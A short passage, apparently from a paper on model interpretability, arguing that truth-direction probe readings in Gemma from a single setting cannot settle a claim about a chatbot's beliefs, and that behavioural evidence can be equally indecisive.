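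The results from Gemma show why such a probe would be hard to trust. A reading that moved with the price could mean acceptance or a shift in the truth direction. Checking the probe on science questions in the same conversation would help, but in Gemma the readings on science questions held steady while others reversed.

Friedman and Duede are therefore right that a reading from a single setting can't establish R1. That doesn't mean behaviour should be the main evidence, because behaviour can also fail to decide between interpretations. The chatbot's checks, for example, fit both the even-handed and the biased interpretation. If a probe had proved reliable in many settings, equal readings for the battery, the starter and the fuse would be evidence for the biased interpretation, and so against R1, that no list of those checks could provide.
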